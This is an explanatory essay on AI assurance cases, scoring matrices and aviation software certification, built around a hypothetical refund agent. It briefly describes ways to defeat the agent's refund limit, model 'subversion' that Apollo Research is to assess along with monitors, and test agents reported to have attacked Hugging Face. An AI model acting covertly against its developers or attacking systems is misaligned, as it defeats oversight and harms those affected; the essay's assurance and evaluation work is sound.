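| Evidence required | The refund policy; a screenshot of the setting | Results of attempts to break the limit; last month's payments, totalled by order |
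| Minimum evidence threshold | Both documents supplied | The system rejects every attempt; no order in the log exceeds $200 without a code; someone outside the payments team designs the attempts |

The attempts in the right-hand column should go beyond a single refund of $201. A tester could submit two $150 refunds on the same order a minute apart, to see whether the system adds them up, and then submit both at the same instant. If the system checks both before it has recorded either, each will appear to be the first refund on the order, and the customer will receive $300. A third attempt could use a manager's code already used on another order. The number of attempts needed depends on the claim, but a few different attacks will usually reveal more about a fixed rule than a thousand repetitions of one attack.

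The two versions of the row would take up about the same space in a spreadsheet, but only the version on the right fails if two simultaneous refunds both go through.

### Combining the results

A matrix for even a modest agent may have dozens of rows, and the person who approves the agent will probably want one overall answer. Lupo and colleagues propose a way to calculate it. They are concerned that companies may soon run more agents than auditors can review, some of which last only seconds. Cybersecurity teams faced a similar problem and moved from occasional audits to continuous monitoring of their *posture*, the current state of their controls. TAIP applies the same idea to AI.

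A claim sits at the top of a tree. Below it are objectives, each tied to one part of the system and one stage of its life, such as stored data during operation. Each objective has risks, and each risk has tests. A test produces a stream of records, each with a time and a result of success or failure, and its score is the fraction of successes. The score of anything higher in the tree is the weighted average of the scores below it:

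$$s = w_1 s_1 + w_2 s_2 + \dots + w_n s_n$$

The organisation chooses weights that reflect the importance of each item and add up to 1. It also sets a pass mark at every level. The final step is to compare the top-level score with bands set by management, such as green, amber and red.

The paper uses the example of an invented firm of 2,000 people that is introducing Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office software, and a custom agent called PolicyHelper. The firm claims that the two systems "maintain data protection and adversarial resistance throughout their lifecycle". Data protection has a weight of 0.60 and resistance to manipulation has a weight of 0.40. Both have a pass mark of 0.80.

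| Branch | Test | Weight in branch | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data protection | Files carry sensitivity labels | 0.35 | 0.78 |
| Data protection | Policies block Copilot from summarising sensitive files | 0.35 | 0.85 |
| Data protection | Logs record interactions | 0.20 | 0.95 |
| Data protection | Controls on unapproved AI tools are active | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Resistance to manipulation | Agent resists automated attacks before release | 0.50 | 0.70 |
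| Resistance to manipulation | Run-time protection is active | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Resistance to manipulation | Access requires strong login and an approved device | 0.20 | 0.90 |

Data protection scores 0.85 and passes. Resistance to manipulation scores 0.77 and fails, mainly because three of the ten automated attacks succeeded. The overall score is 0.60 × 0.85 + 0.40 × 0.77, or about 81.8%. The board's pass mark is 80%, so the claim passes with a status of "Green with Exceptions", and someone is assigned to fix the failed branch.

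The claim was that the systems maintain both data protection and adversarial resistance, yet it passed even though the result for one of the two was not good enough. The weights make this easy. If all ten attacks had succeeded and every other test had a perfect score, the total would be 0.60 × 1 + 0.40 × 0.50, which is exactly 80%, and the claim would still pass.

A smaller example in the paper has the same problem, even though it has only one branch. The claim that the firm detects and deals with any decline in a model's performance rests on one risk with one test. The test succeeds 90% of the time, which is below the 95% pass mark for the risk. But the overall claim is rated green from 90% upward, so it is green even though its only risk has failed.

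Lupo and colleagues recognise that averages can hide local failures. Their answer is to check each item separately and keep a visible record of every exception. This works if whoever approves the system reads the exceptions, but a manager with a dashboard of 200 agents may look only at the colours. A simpler safeguard is to require certain rows to pass before calculating any average. For the refund agent, the retailer could apply this rule to the payment limit, because excellent logging should not compensate for a limit that customers can evade.

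The paper also compares TAIP with 13 existing frameworks for auditing AI, selected by screening 19,069 records and then 124 full texts. It uses 22 yes-or-no questions to score each framework from 0 to 5 on governance, operations and audit. A score of 4 means a framework specifies what is needed for continuous, automated assurance. CapAI, a procedure for checking conformity with the EU AI Act, scored 3, 2 and 2. The AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) scored 2, 1 and 0. A blockchain-based proposal scored 4 for operations but 0 for the other two. Only TAIP scored 4 on all three.

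This result gives little evidence about which framework would make an agent safer. The authors designed the scale around the features TAIP was meant to have, then scored TAIP themselves. They acknowledge the risk of bias and cite their strict scoring rules as a safeguard. The scale does support a narrower finding, that most of the 13 frameworks rely on documents and leave people to collect the evidence by hand. The scale also doesn't let a framework make up for weak governance with strong operations. A similar rule would have improved TAIP itself, because in the Copilot example strong data protection makes up for weak resistance to attack.

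### Evidence that a control exists

The Copilot example has a more common weakness. One of the tests under resistance to manipulation checks whether Microsoft's run-time protection is active, but not whether it stops an attack. The login test is similarly limited, since a login can keep strangers out but does nothing about a malicious instruction in a document that an authorised employee asks the agent to read. These two tests make up half the branch's weight.

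Lupo and colleagues acknowledge that TAIP collects and combines the results that controls produce, and assumes that someone else has checked the controls. Any matrix can come to rely on the same assumption, because evidence that a control exists is much easier to obtain than evidence that it works. A policy document, a training certificate or a screenshot takes minutes to find, but showing that the control works requires someone to try to defeat it or to examine what it did over several weeks.

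A good test for any item in the evidence column is whether it would look different if the control had failed. The refund policy would read the same whether or not the payment system enforced it. A screenshot showing "Limit: $200" would look the same whether the limit applied to each payment or to each order. A log that totals last month's refunds by order would look different, because it would show an order with $300 of refunds and no manager's code. The policy and the screenshot may still belong in the file because they show what the control is supposed to do, but they can't establish that it works.

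Even a record that a control ran may not be enough evidence that it worked. Koch points out that proving a guardrail check took place does not prove that its decision was right. If a model approved 500 actions last month, the log shows 500 approvals, but someone still has to read a sample of the actions to estimate how many deserved approval.

### Hazards that fall between rows

A system can be unsafe even when every row in its matrix is accurate, well tested and passed. The problem usually occurs where one team's responsibility ends and another's begins.

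Suppose the refund agent pays as soon as a customer requests a return label, because customers dislike waiting. The matrix contains these rows:

| Control objective | Duty-holder | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The agent refunds only orders with a return on file | Customer service manager | Pass |
| Refunds on one order never total more than $200 without a manager's code | Payments team | Pass |
| Staff record every returned parcel on the day it arrives | Warehouse manager | Pass |

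Some customers discover that they can request a return label, take the refund and keep the goods. Each of these orders has a return on file, and each refund is below the limit. The warehouse has recorded every parcel that arrived and has no reason to record the missing ones. If this happens 300 times a month with an average refund of $60, the retailer loses $18,000 a month while all three rows in the matrix stay green. The main claim also remains true, as it would in the bank-details theft.

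More testing within the three rows would not reveal the problem. The retailer needs another row, which could require that every refund have a matching parcel within 14 days and that someone investigate any refund without one. It also needs one duty-holder for that row, with access to both the payment and warehouse records. Otherwise each team can reasonably assume the other is comparing them.

Agents are especially prone to this kind of failure because they combine actions that separate departments used to carry out. Koch suggests asking whether a control takes account of earlier actions and work delegated to other agents, or checks each request in isolation. The equivalent for a matrix is to follow a complete case from the customer's first message to its last consequence and ask at each handover which row would catch a mistake. In this example, the gap is between "the agent pays" and "the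 parcel arrives".

The retailer can also check that every hazard on its list has a row in the matrix and that every row matches a listed hazard. If a hazard has no row, nobody is controlling it, while an unmatched row may be there only because it was in a template. This quick check catches simple omissions, but it can't find a hazard that nobody listed, and the missing parcels might never have been on the list. It also doesn't show that three rows for the same hazard are enough to control it. The matrix has no column for that reasoning, so the retailer has to record it elsewhere.

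## Writing an assurance case

An assurance case lets the retailer record the reasoning that its matrix has no column for. The writer starts with the top claim, divides it until each part is small enough to support with evidence, and then checks every step for reasons it might be wrong. In practice, the steps don't always happen in this order, because an objection found late can force a change to the top claim.

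### Building the refund agent's argument

The *top claim* is the statement the approver will rely on. For the refund agent, it is the main claim from the matrix, that fewer than 1 task in 10,000 ends in an unauthorised refund. The retailer could make the broader claim that the agent is acceptably safe, but it would then also have to argue about leaked customer data and missing parcels. A full safety case would put a separate claim for each of these, along with the refund claim, beneath the broader one.

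*Context* defines the claim's terms and states where the claim applies. Here the retailer can reuse its definitions of a task and an unauthorised refund, along with the operating conditions and the table of permissions.

The *argument strategy* is how the writer divides the claim. Here it makes sense to divide unauthorised refunds by what prevents them. Software stops any refund that would take an order past $200 without a manager's code. Preventing the rest, such as a $60 refund on an order from last year, depends on the judgement of the model or a manager. Every unauthorised refund either breaks the $200 rule or doesn't, so the division covers them all.

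Each part becomes a *subclaim*, which needs either evidence or smaller subclaims beneath it. The retailer also has to write down its *assumptions*, the statements it relies on without supporting them. The argument then looks like this:

- 1 (top claim). In the stated operating conditions, fewer than 1 task in 10,000 ends in an unauthorised refund.
- 1.1. The payment system never lets refunds on one order exceed $200 without a manager's code. *Evidence:* the system's settings, and the results of attempts to break the limit, including two refunds at the same instant.
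- 1.2. On tasks like those in the test, the rate of all other unauthorised refunds is below 1 in 10,000. *Evidence:* 30,000 complete test tasks in which independent scorers found no unauthorised refund.
- 1.2.1. The scorers recognise an unauthorised refund when they see one. *Evidence:* their results on cases where the retailer planted a known bad refund.
- 1.3. The test tasks represent real ones, so the rate carries over to live work.
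- 1.3.1. The agent in the test had the same model version, instructions, tools and permissions as the live agent. *Evidence:* configuration records for both.
- 1.3.2. The messages and orders in the test resemble those the live agent receives, including dishonest ones. *Evidence:* a random draw from recent cases, and a comparison with the latest month.
- 1.3.3. Managers treated escalated test cases as they treat real ones. *Evidence:* the test cases went into their ordinary queue without a label.
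- Assumption A. Order records show the correct price and delivery date.
- Assumption B. The vendor does not change the model without changing its version name.

### What the table row leaves unstated

The matrix row required 30,000 clean test tasks and scorers from outside the development team. It didn't mention managers, the scorers' accuracy or the age of the test messages, and any of these could make the top claim false even if the row's requirements were met.

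If the agent escalates 1,000 of its 20,000 monthly tasks, and managers wrongly approve 1 in 500 of those because the agent's summary misled them about the delivery date, the result is two unauthorised refunds a month. Those two refunds use up the whole allowance of 1 in 10,000, even if the agent makes no mistakes on its own. If the testers had stopped each task at escalation, they would not have known the outcome of about 1,500 of the 30,000 tasks. The word "complete" in the row was meant to rule this out, but someone in a hurry could easily miss it.

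The strength of the evidence also depends on how many bad refunds the scorers catch. If they find only 80 of 100 planted ones, a clean run of 30,000 tasks shows only that the rate is below about 1.25 in 10,000. The retailer would need 37,500 clean tasks to support its original claim of a rate below 1 in 10,000.

The subclaim that test tasks represent real ones is the hardest to support. Customers might start sharing a phrase that gets the agent to accept a late return one time in ten. If the phrase appears in 20 of the month's 20,000 tasks, it produces two unauthorised refunds on average, and the top claim is false. A test on messages from before the phrase spread would miss this, however large the sample.

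Checking live work helps, but slowly. If staff review a random tenth of all tasks, they'll see one of those two monthly refunds about once every five months. They would do better to concentrate on late returns and customers who claim repeatedly, and keep a smaller random sample for unexpected problems.

Writing out the strategy also reveals a possible improvement to the agent. The retailer left late returns to the model's judgement, but deciding whether a return is late only requires comparing two dates. The payment system could compare them, and could also check the refund against the price paid. If the order records are correct, a rule enforcing these checks would provide much of the assurance that the 30,000 test tasks were meant to provide. Assumption A would become more important, so the retailer should probably turn it into a subclaim and support it with evidence.

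### Searching for defeaters

The retailer should next look for objections to its own argument. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby built Assurance 2.0 around this search. They aim for an *indefeasible* argument, one where people who have looked hard for objections can think of no credible new information that would change the decision. They allow only a few kinds of step in an argument, which makes it easier to see where objections might arise. A writer can make a vague claim precise, divide a claim into parts, calculate one value from others, incorporate a piece of evidence, or substitute a claim about one thing for a claim about another.

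The retailer uses substitution when it treats the rate on test tasks as the rate on live ones. Assurance 2.0 requires a *side-claim* that justifies such a step, and here the side-claim is that the test tasks represent live ones. A defeater can apply to the side-claim even if the test results are correct.

| Defeater | What the retailer does about it | Doubt that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Customers find wording that older messages lack | Testers write dishonest messages of their own; staff review suspicious live refunds | New wording may work until a review catches it |
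| The vendor changes the model under the same name | The contract requires notice; the retailer repeats a fixed set of tasks every day | The fixed set may miss a small change |
| Scorers overlook unauthorised refunds | The retailer plants known examples and adjusts the number of tasks | Scorers may do worse on kinds nobody planted |
| Order records contain wrong delivery dates | Staff compare a sample with the courier's records | The courier may have made the same mistake |

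If a defeater turns out to be true, the retailer has to repair the system, weaken the claim or accept the problem. If the defeater turns out to be false, Bloomfield and Rushby would still keep it in the case, with the answer, so that a later assessor can see that someone considered it.

The doubt that remains after this is called *residual doubt*. The retailer should record how bad the consequences could be and who accepted them. Suppose the true rate is ten times the limit, or 20 unauthorised refunds a month. The retailer can lose at most $200 per order without a manager's code, so it would lose at most $4,000 a month plus whatever managers approved by mistake. A retailer may well accept that. But the estimate relies on the payment check, so a defeater against the check would increase the residual doubt about everything else.

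### Types and templates for AI systems

Few teams have written an assurance case for an agent before, and several groups have tried to give them a starting point. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) say that organisations use the same words differently, so one team's "robustness claim" may have little in common with another's. They sort claims into three types. For the refund agent, an *assertion-based* claim could be that the error rate is below 1 in 10,000, a *constraint-based* claim that refunds stay within $200 per order, and a *capability-based* claim that the agent cannot edit bank details.

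Their argument types describe how evidence is supposed to support a claim:

| Argument type | How the refund agent's case might use it |
|---|---|
| Demonstrative | Testers tried to exceed the limit and the system rejected every attempt |
| Comparative | The agent makes fewer unauthorised refunds than staff did |
| Causal or explanatory | The agent holds no credentials for the accounts database, so it can't change bank details |
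| Risk-based | Unauthorised refunds are rare enough, and small enough, for the retailer to accept the loss |
| Normative | The agent's handling of returns follows the rules in consumer law |

The evidence falls into seven types: empirical tests, studies of a system's mechanisms, comparisons, expert judgement, formal methods such as mathematical proof, data from live operation, and model-based evidence such as simulation. Lee and colleagues expect these types to overlap. For example, a test that compares the agent with human staff is both empirical and comparative, and the writer need not choose between the two.

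The paper adds templates and patterns because writers can't put a case together from a list of types alone. Its template runs from a top-level claim through subclaims to arguments and evidence, with criteria for the quality of the evidence. A *pattern* is a smaller piece of reasoning that writers can reuse for a recurring problem. The four patterns cover capabilities that developers discover only by testing, comparisons where no correct answer exists, systems that keep changing, and decisions that depend on a risk threshold. The paper applies this approach to an AI system that helps a government evaluate tenders.

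Two of these problems affect the refund agent directly. The vendor may update its model without notice, so the retailer can't freeze the system it has assured, as an aircraft maker can. Outperforming human staff also doesn't show that the agent is safe. If staff made three unauthorised refunds per 10,000 tasks and the agent makes one, the agent is an improvement, but nobody certified the staff as safe. Lee and colleagues point out that such comparisons replace deduction with statistical inference, which weakens the argument.

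MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, proposed a claims-based method for military AI in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025). The method applies throughout a system's life and requires grounds for confidence that the system will meet its mission goals without unacceptable risk. The mission goals matter for agents because an agent can be safe but useless. A refund agent that refused every customer would never issue an unauthorised refund, so the retailer's top claim would be true. A second claim, such as that the agent pays at least 95% of valid refunds without help, would prevent the retailer from approving such an agent.

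The BIG (balanced, integrated and grounded) argument covers more of a system's surroundings. Habli and colleagues call an argument *balanced* if it weighs safety against other values such as fairness and privacy, *integrated* if it connects technical claims with social and ethical ones, and *grounded* if it relies on established safety practice such as hazard analysis. One of their examples is a system that recommends treatment for sepsis in intensive care. One clinical claim is that the system won't recommend a drug that raises blood pressure for a patient whose blood pressure is already high. That claim depends on a technical claim about how training penalised this mistake, so the case has to link the two.

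The argument has four branches, and each gives the retailer a different job:

- **Ethics:** show that the agent doesn't prevent fraud by turning away customers who write poor English.
- **System safety:** cover the payment check, the managers and the monitoring of live work.
- **Purpose-built models:** justify the training data of any model made for one task, such as a fraud detector.
- **General-purpose models:** use the vendor's evaluations and audits of the language model.

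The retailer has no fraud detector, so its case can omit the third branch, but it still needs the other three. That is a lot of work for an agent that pays $60 refunds. Habli and colleagues expect the amount of detail to grow with the novelty, uncertainty and importance of the system, so the retailer's ethics branch could be fairly short, while an agent that recommends sepsis treatment would need a longer one.

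### OpenAI's safety cases for training

The retailer writes its case before it releases a finished agent, but OpenAI has started to ask for one earlier, while a model is still in training. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI dated 28 September 2026, argues that frontier reinforcement learning runs should not continue without structured safety documentation. Reinforcement learning trains a model by letting it attempt tasks and rewarding the attempts that score well. The model already takes actions during such a run, so it can do harm before anyone deploys it. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked the AI company Hugging Face.

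The documentation covers three layers of protection. *Alignment training* is meant to make the model behave as intended, *containment* restricts what it can reach, and *monitoring* detects bad behaviour that gets past the other two. According to 卜's article *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, another team member then looks for holes in the case, independently assesses the risk and writes a dissenting report. The training team has to respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head or a vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Each of them can veto the run.

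The guidelines also make the senior leader in charge of a run answerable for its safety case, and link this to performance reviews. Internal oversight bodies can read the case, and auditors get enough access to check it. OpenAI must have a plan ready to pause every affected run at once if someone finds a problem that might invalidate the case, such as a new security weakness. Training stops while the company investigates the problem, which Assurance 2.0 would call a defeater.

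The dissenting report is the most useful part of this for other organisations, because it requires few resources and gives one named person the job of disagreeing. A colleague knows where the weak points are, but may share the team's assumptions and will have to keep working with its members afterwards. An outsider is less likely to have either problem, but also less likely to know the weak points. The retailer could ask a member of its fraud team, who knows how customers cheat and has no stake in releasing the agent.

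The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that OpenAI's guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment. A business that builds on an OpenAI model therefore can't treat them as a safety case for its own product. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that it will struggle to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability adds its own complexity.

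The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thinks the guidelines would be a large improvement if OpenAI followed all of them, but doubts they would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He worries about relying on a list of remaining risks, and would give vetoes to the board and to technical staff so that no single level of management holds them all. He would also count an attempt at harmful behaviour as an incident even when a safeguard stops it. This would improve the evidence, because a record of successful harm alone is weak evidence of how often the safeguards were needed.

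OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes safety cases as part of the company's working process. It divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before the model moves to the next stage. OpenAI relies mainly on containment and monitoring during training, when it is less sure of the model's alignment. As the model gains wider access, alignment and controls on the surrounding system matter more. A safety argument that was adequate for training would therefore rely on the wrong safeguards if OpenAI reused it for release. OpenAI says that the new requirements slow its releases but give it more confidence in them.

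This is the company's own account of its own process, which makes outside checks valuable. In OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, the company named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its first assessors. As thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports, OpenAI intends their work to complement its safety cases. Apollo, which is sending a team of six for four months, will examine four claims about *subversion*, meaning covert action by a model against its developer's intentions:

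- Training did not encourage subversion.
- Demanding tests do not provoke it.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

These claims depend on one another, which a table could easily obscure. If monitors can't detect the reasoning behind subversion, detecting no attempts during tests or internal use is weak evidence that none took place. Apollo should therefore establish the claim about detection before giving much weight to a clean record.

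Apollo plans to publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but objects that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September.

### Objections from safety engineers and sceptics

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) support safety cases, but in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* they sharply criticise frontier AI developers for adopting the name without much of the method. Writers on frontier AI usually justify safety cases by citing their use in nuclear power or aviation. The critics reply that this justification doesn't apply unless those writers also adopt the techniques used in those industries. Habli also worked on the BIG argument, which offers an alternative.

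Feakins and colleagues' main complaint is that work on frontier AI safety cases often starts too late. In established practice, engineers start the case when they start the design and maintain it until they retire the system. In much of the work on frontier AI, researchers ask only whether a finished model is safe to deploy, and answer by testing it for dangerous behaviour. Feakins and colleagues compare this with aircraft, which are safe because of engineering decisions throughout their development, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash." They also find faults in how cases are constructed. In one published template, evidence sits directly beneath a claim that the system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, with no argument for why the evidence is sufficient.

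Part of the reply is that the critics describe the field too narrowly. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), one of the papers they discuss, covers whether a system is safe enough to develop as well as to deploy. Its opening pages define development to include design, training and fine-tuning. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that this paper and a few others discuss earlier stages, but find the treatment brief. OpenAI's guidelines address more of the complaint because they require documentation during training.

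Another reply is that an AI model's behaviour is harder to explain from its design. Lee and colleagues observe that developers discover many of a model's capabilities only after training it, whereas an aircraft engineer can usually trace a behaviour to a part and a specification. This explains why frontier cases rely so heavily on tests, but it doesn't excuse leaving out decisions the developer controlled, such as what data to use and what the model could access. The refund agent's case supports the critics. Its best-supported subclaim concerns the $200 limit, which the retailer designed into the payment system, and its weakest concerns how well a test predicts the model's behaviour.

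Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, makes a more fundamental objection in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). Because of *confirmation bias*, people arguing that a system is safe tend to notice evidence that agrees with them and explain away the rest. She would have engineers try to show that the system is unsafe, as they do in hazard analysis. Under her approach, the retailer's team would first ask how the agent could lose the most money, and the phone confirmation for new bank details would be one of the answers.

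Defeaters, dissenting reports and vetoes are attempts to meet Leveson's objection without giving up the argument. They help only if the people looking for problems want to find some. A team can fill a table with defeaters it already knows how to answer, and the table will look thorough. Leveson's criticism also applies to a matrix, since someone collecting evidence to fill a row has the same reason to stop at the first favourable result. An assessor can reasonably ask whether the search changed anything. If 40 defeaters led to no change in the agent, its permissions or its claims, the search was weak unless the first design was remarkably good.

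Some AI researchers have similar doubts. According to Feakins and colleagues, Ryan Greenblatt thinks safety cases have bad "epistemic effects", meaning that they distort how developers form beliefs, and would prefer developers to concentrate on gathering evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case consists largely of evidence about risk that the team gathers throughout development. They concede that a badly made one is "paper safety", a document that justifies whatever the developer has already built. The loss of a Nimrod aircraft is the usual cautionary example. Greenblatt's worry seems justified when the writer starts the safety case after the developer has decided to release the system.

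None of this settles whether safety cases make systems safer. Habli and colleagues cite three works that point to a lack of robust evidence that safety cases are effective as a form of regulation, including one by Leveson and a study for NASA, *Understanding What It Means for Assurance Cases to "Work"* (Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill, 2017).

Evidence that safety cases reduce harm is scarce because it is hard to collect. Serious accidents are rare, so a regulator could wait decades for a difference to appear. Companies that write careful cases may also be careful about everything else, which makes the effect of the cases hard to isolate. Experiments can test how well reviewers spot flaws in an argument, but not whether the system hurts fewer people. This weak evidence doesn't show that safety cases have no benefit, but a regulator that makes them compulsory is imposing a real burden based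 on a plausible idea.

Agents that do frequent, low-stakes tasks, such as issuing refunds, may offer a better opportunity to compare the two methods. A large retailer with 40 such agents could randomly assign half the teams to write an assurance case and the other half to complete a claim-and-evidence matrix, with the same budget for each. It could then count the faults each team found before release and the losses in the six months after. The results might not apply to nuclear plants.

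### UL 4600 and its required prompts

UL 4600, the *Standard for Safety for the Evaluation of Autonomous Products*, already combines a written argument with something close to a matrix. Underwriters Laboratories, an American safety organisation, first published it in 2020. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, led the drafting. It deals mainly with self-driving vehicles that have no human driver to take over, and it requires the developer to write a safety case for an independent assessor to examine.

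The developer chooses the argument, the technology and the tests. UL 4600 adds a long list of *prompts*, which are topics for the case to address. They include road hazards, maintenance, the behaviour of other road users and software updates. Some prompts are mandatory, and others are only recommendations. The developer may set aside the rest if they make no sense for the vehicle or if it gives an acceptable reason. The list also includes pitfalls, which are mistakes people have made in similar arguments.

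Writers of free-form safety cases can leave out a hazard simply because it didn't occur to them. The prompts help prevent this, since a developer who has never thought about emergency vehicles has to consider them when a prompt mentions them. Unlike on a checklist, the developer can't just answer "yes", but must write an argument that explains how the vehicle deals with the hazard and points to the evidence.

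Under UL 4600, developers should also attach measurements to their claims and keep collecting them after release. For example, a developer who claims that a vehicle keeps a safe distance from cyclists counts how often it gets too close. A high count shows that the claim was wrong, even if nobody was hurt. For the refund agent, the developer would count refunds with no matching parcel after 14 days.

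A retailer could borrow the method for its agent. Its prompts might include simultaneous payments, model updates by the vendor, managers who approve without reading, and harm from a series of permitted actions. It would be hard to know what else to list. UL 4600 could draw on a century of road accidents and years of trials with autonomous vehicles, while companies have used agents with access to payments for only a short time. The standard also sets no pass mark for a vehicle's performance, so after a developer has answered every prompt, the assessor still has to decide whether the answers are good enough.

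## How aviation combines objective tables with safety arguments

UL 4600 requires a written argument, but regulators of aircraft software accept compliance with a table of objectives. The official documents give little of the reasoning that connects those objectives to safety. In European air traffic management, each change requires an explicit argument. Aviation therefore has decades of experience with both approaches, including fatal accidents under each.

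### From a hazard to a software level

Before anyone writes software, the builder of an aeroplane works out what could happen if each function failed. The *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) describes how the severity of the result, together with any protection built into the system's architecture, determines the function's development assurance level. DO-178C then specifies how much the software team has to show at that level.

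The levels run from A to E. *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (Umer, 2025) gives the number of objectives at each level, and Rushby (2017) counts those that need *independence*, meaning that someone other than the author must check the work.

| Level | Worst effect of a software fault | Objectives | With independence | Code the tests must cover |
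|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: many deaths, loss of the aircraft | 71 | 33 | Every condition within every decision |
| B | Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 69 | 21 | Both outcomes of every decision |
| C | Major: much more work for the crew, physical distress | 62 | 8 | Every statement |
| D | Minor: slightly more work for the crew | 26 | 5 | No requirement |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 | 0 | No requirement |

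Moving from Level B to Level A adds only two objectives, but the developer has to achieve twelve more of them with independence. The number of objectives rises most between Levels D and C, where DO-178C starts to cover the software's internals as well as what it does. Even at Level E, the developer has to justify the classification to the authority.

The table does not prescribe a development method. Umer compared two similar aerospace projects, one run in short cycles and the other in the traditional sequence of design, coding and testing. He reports that the short-cycle project met the Level A objectives with 76% less effort per requirement. With only two projects, the saving could be due to the teams as much as the method, but the comparison illustrates how much freedom the objectives allow.

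### One objective, from requirement to evidence

Suppose an aircraft has a system requirement to sound a warning if it descends below 500 feet with its landing gear up. A software engineer turns this into a high-level requirement: if the height is below 500 feet and any leg of the gear is not locked down, the software must switch on the warning within half a second.

Objective A-3.1 in DO-178C is that high-level requirements comply with system requirements. A reviewer compares the two and might find that the engineer's first draft mentioned only the nose leg of the landing gear. The engineer corrects the draft, the reviewer checks it again, and the result goes into Software Verification Results, a required output. Holloway and Graydon (2018) trace this objective through the levels in *Explicate ’78*. It applies at Level D and above, but the reviewer must be someone other than the engineer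 only at Levels A and B. DO-178C describes activities for meeting its objectives, but a developer may use others if the certification authority agrees.

Level C and the stricter levels add objectives that extend the chain. Low-level requirements must comply with high-level ones, source code with low-level requirements, and the finished program with both sets of requirements. Trace data link each item to the one above it, so an investigator can trace a line of code back to the 500-foot warning.

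The coverage rules also become stricter. The warning depends on one decision with two conditions, a low aircraft and raised gear. At Level C, a single test with both conditions true would be enough, because it would run the statement that sounds the alarm. Level B also requires a test of the other outcome, such as a high aircraft with its gear down. Both tests would pass even if the programmer had typed "or" instead of "and". At Level A, the tests must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself, which is called *modified condition/decision coverage*. The tester must therefore try a low aircraft with its gear down, and the faulty program would wrongly sound the alarm.

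### The argument behind the tables

Holloway and Graydon of NASA reconstructed the reasoning behind DO-178C for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and drew it in a version of Goal Structuring Notation. They followed the text closely, speculated as little as possible about the reasons behind it, and finished reconstructing the argument before evaluating it. MITRE's earlier attempt, on the previous edition, had simply turned each chapter into a claim.

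At Level D, the main conclusion is that the software performs its intended function at an acceptable level of safety. Two premises support it:

- The high-level requirements are a satisfactory refinement of the system requirements allocated to the software.
- The finished program is a satisfactory refinement of the high-level requirements.

Both premises are about correctness, but the conclusion is partly about safety. Holloway and Graydon point out that correct software is not necessarily safe. The inference works here only because a separate safety process is supposed to have put everything needed for safety into the system requirements. That process must also examine any *derived requirements*, which the software team adds during development. If the safety process misses a hazard or sets the level too low, a team can meet every applicable objective and still produce dangerous software.

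A *confidence argument* accompanies the main argument and addresses whether people should trust the evidence. It covers planning, checks on the testing itself, configuration management, quality assurance and dealings with the certification authority. Everything that Level A adds to Level B is part of the confidence argument.

The reconstruction has large gaps in its reasoning. At Level D, DO-178C requires the high-level requirements to comply with the system requirements, to be accurate and consistent, and to be traceable. Level C adds that they must be verifiable and conform to standards, and that the algorithms must be accurate. Neither DO-178C nor its supporting documents explain why three properties are enough at Level D but six are necessary at Level C, so Holloway and Graydon could write only that the listed properties are sufficient for each level.

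Holloway and Graydon could have guessed at better reasons for the objectives, but they expected the guesses to start arguments. The committee that wrote DO-178C had tried to produce a full rationale. Its members broadly agreed that nearly all the objectives were necessary, but not on why, and they disagreed even more about which objectives belonged at which level. Holloway and Graydon suspect that this helps to explain why different assessors ask for different amounts of evidence. It also makes it hard for a developer to replace an objective with something else, because the table doesn't show what protection would be lost.

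How well the reconstruction matches the committee's thinking is partly a matter of judgement. The FAA's former chief scientist for software criticised early versions, and audiences at two conferences raised no strong doubts about the overall match. Holloway and Graydon don't claim that their argument is the only possible one or the best.

Aviation's safety record offers some support for the objective tables. In a 2015 paper reprinted with the reconstruction, Holloway wrote that nobody had attributed a fatal commercial aircraft accident to a software failure. But experienced engineers, backup systems and pilots also contributed to that record. In *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, Graydon and Holloway acknowledge that little is known about whether software safety standards "work", or even what "working" would mean.

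### Overarching Properties

The reconstruction contributed to the first draft of the *Overarching Properties*, which the FAA hoped would become the basis of an optional alternative to the tables. The applicant would argue that a product has three properties:

- **Intent:** the behaviour that the engineers have defined is correct and complete with respect to the behaviour that people want.
- **Correctness:** the product does what the engineers defined, in the conditions they can foresee.
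- **Innocuity:** anything in the product that the defined behaviour doesn't require has no unacceptable effect.

The properties' names are only labels, and as Daw and Holloway explain, their meaning comes from three full statements and eight definitions. NASA (2022) used the statements to teach people how to construct and assess the arguments. An applicant who uses the properties therefore moves from filling in a table to writing something much closer to an assurance case.

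The refund agent shows how the three properties differ. If the retailer wanted to limit refunds to $200 per order but its written rule limits each payment instead, the agent fails on intent. If the rule covers the order but the program lets two simultaneous refunds exceed the limit, the agent fails on correctness. Innocuity is harder to show because the language model can do a vast number of things that nobody needs from a refund agent, such as promising a customer a free replacement. In ordinary software, engineers can look for code that serves no requirement and remove it or show that it is harmless, but the retailer can't remove the model's ability to make promises.

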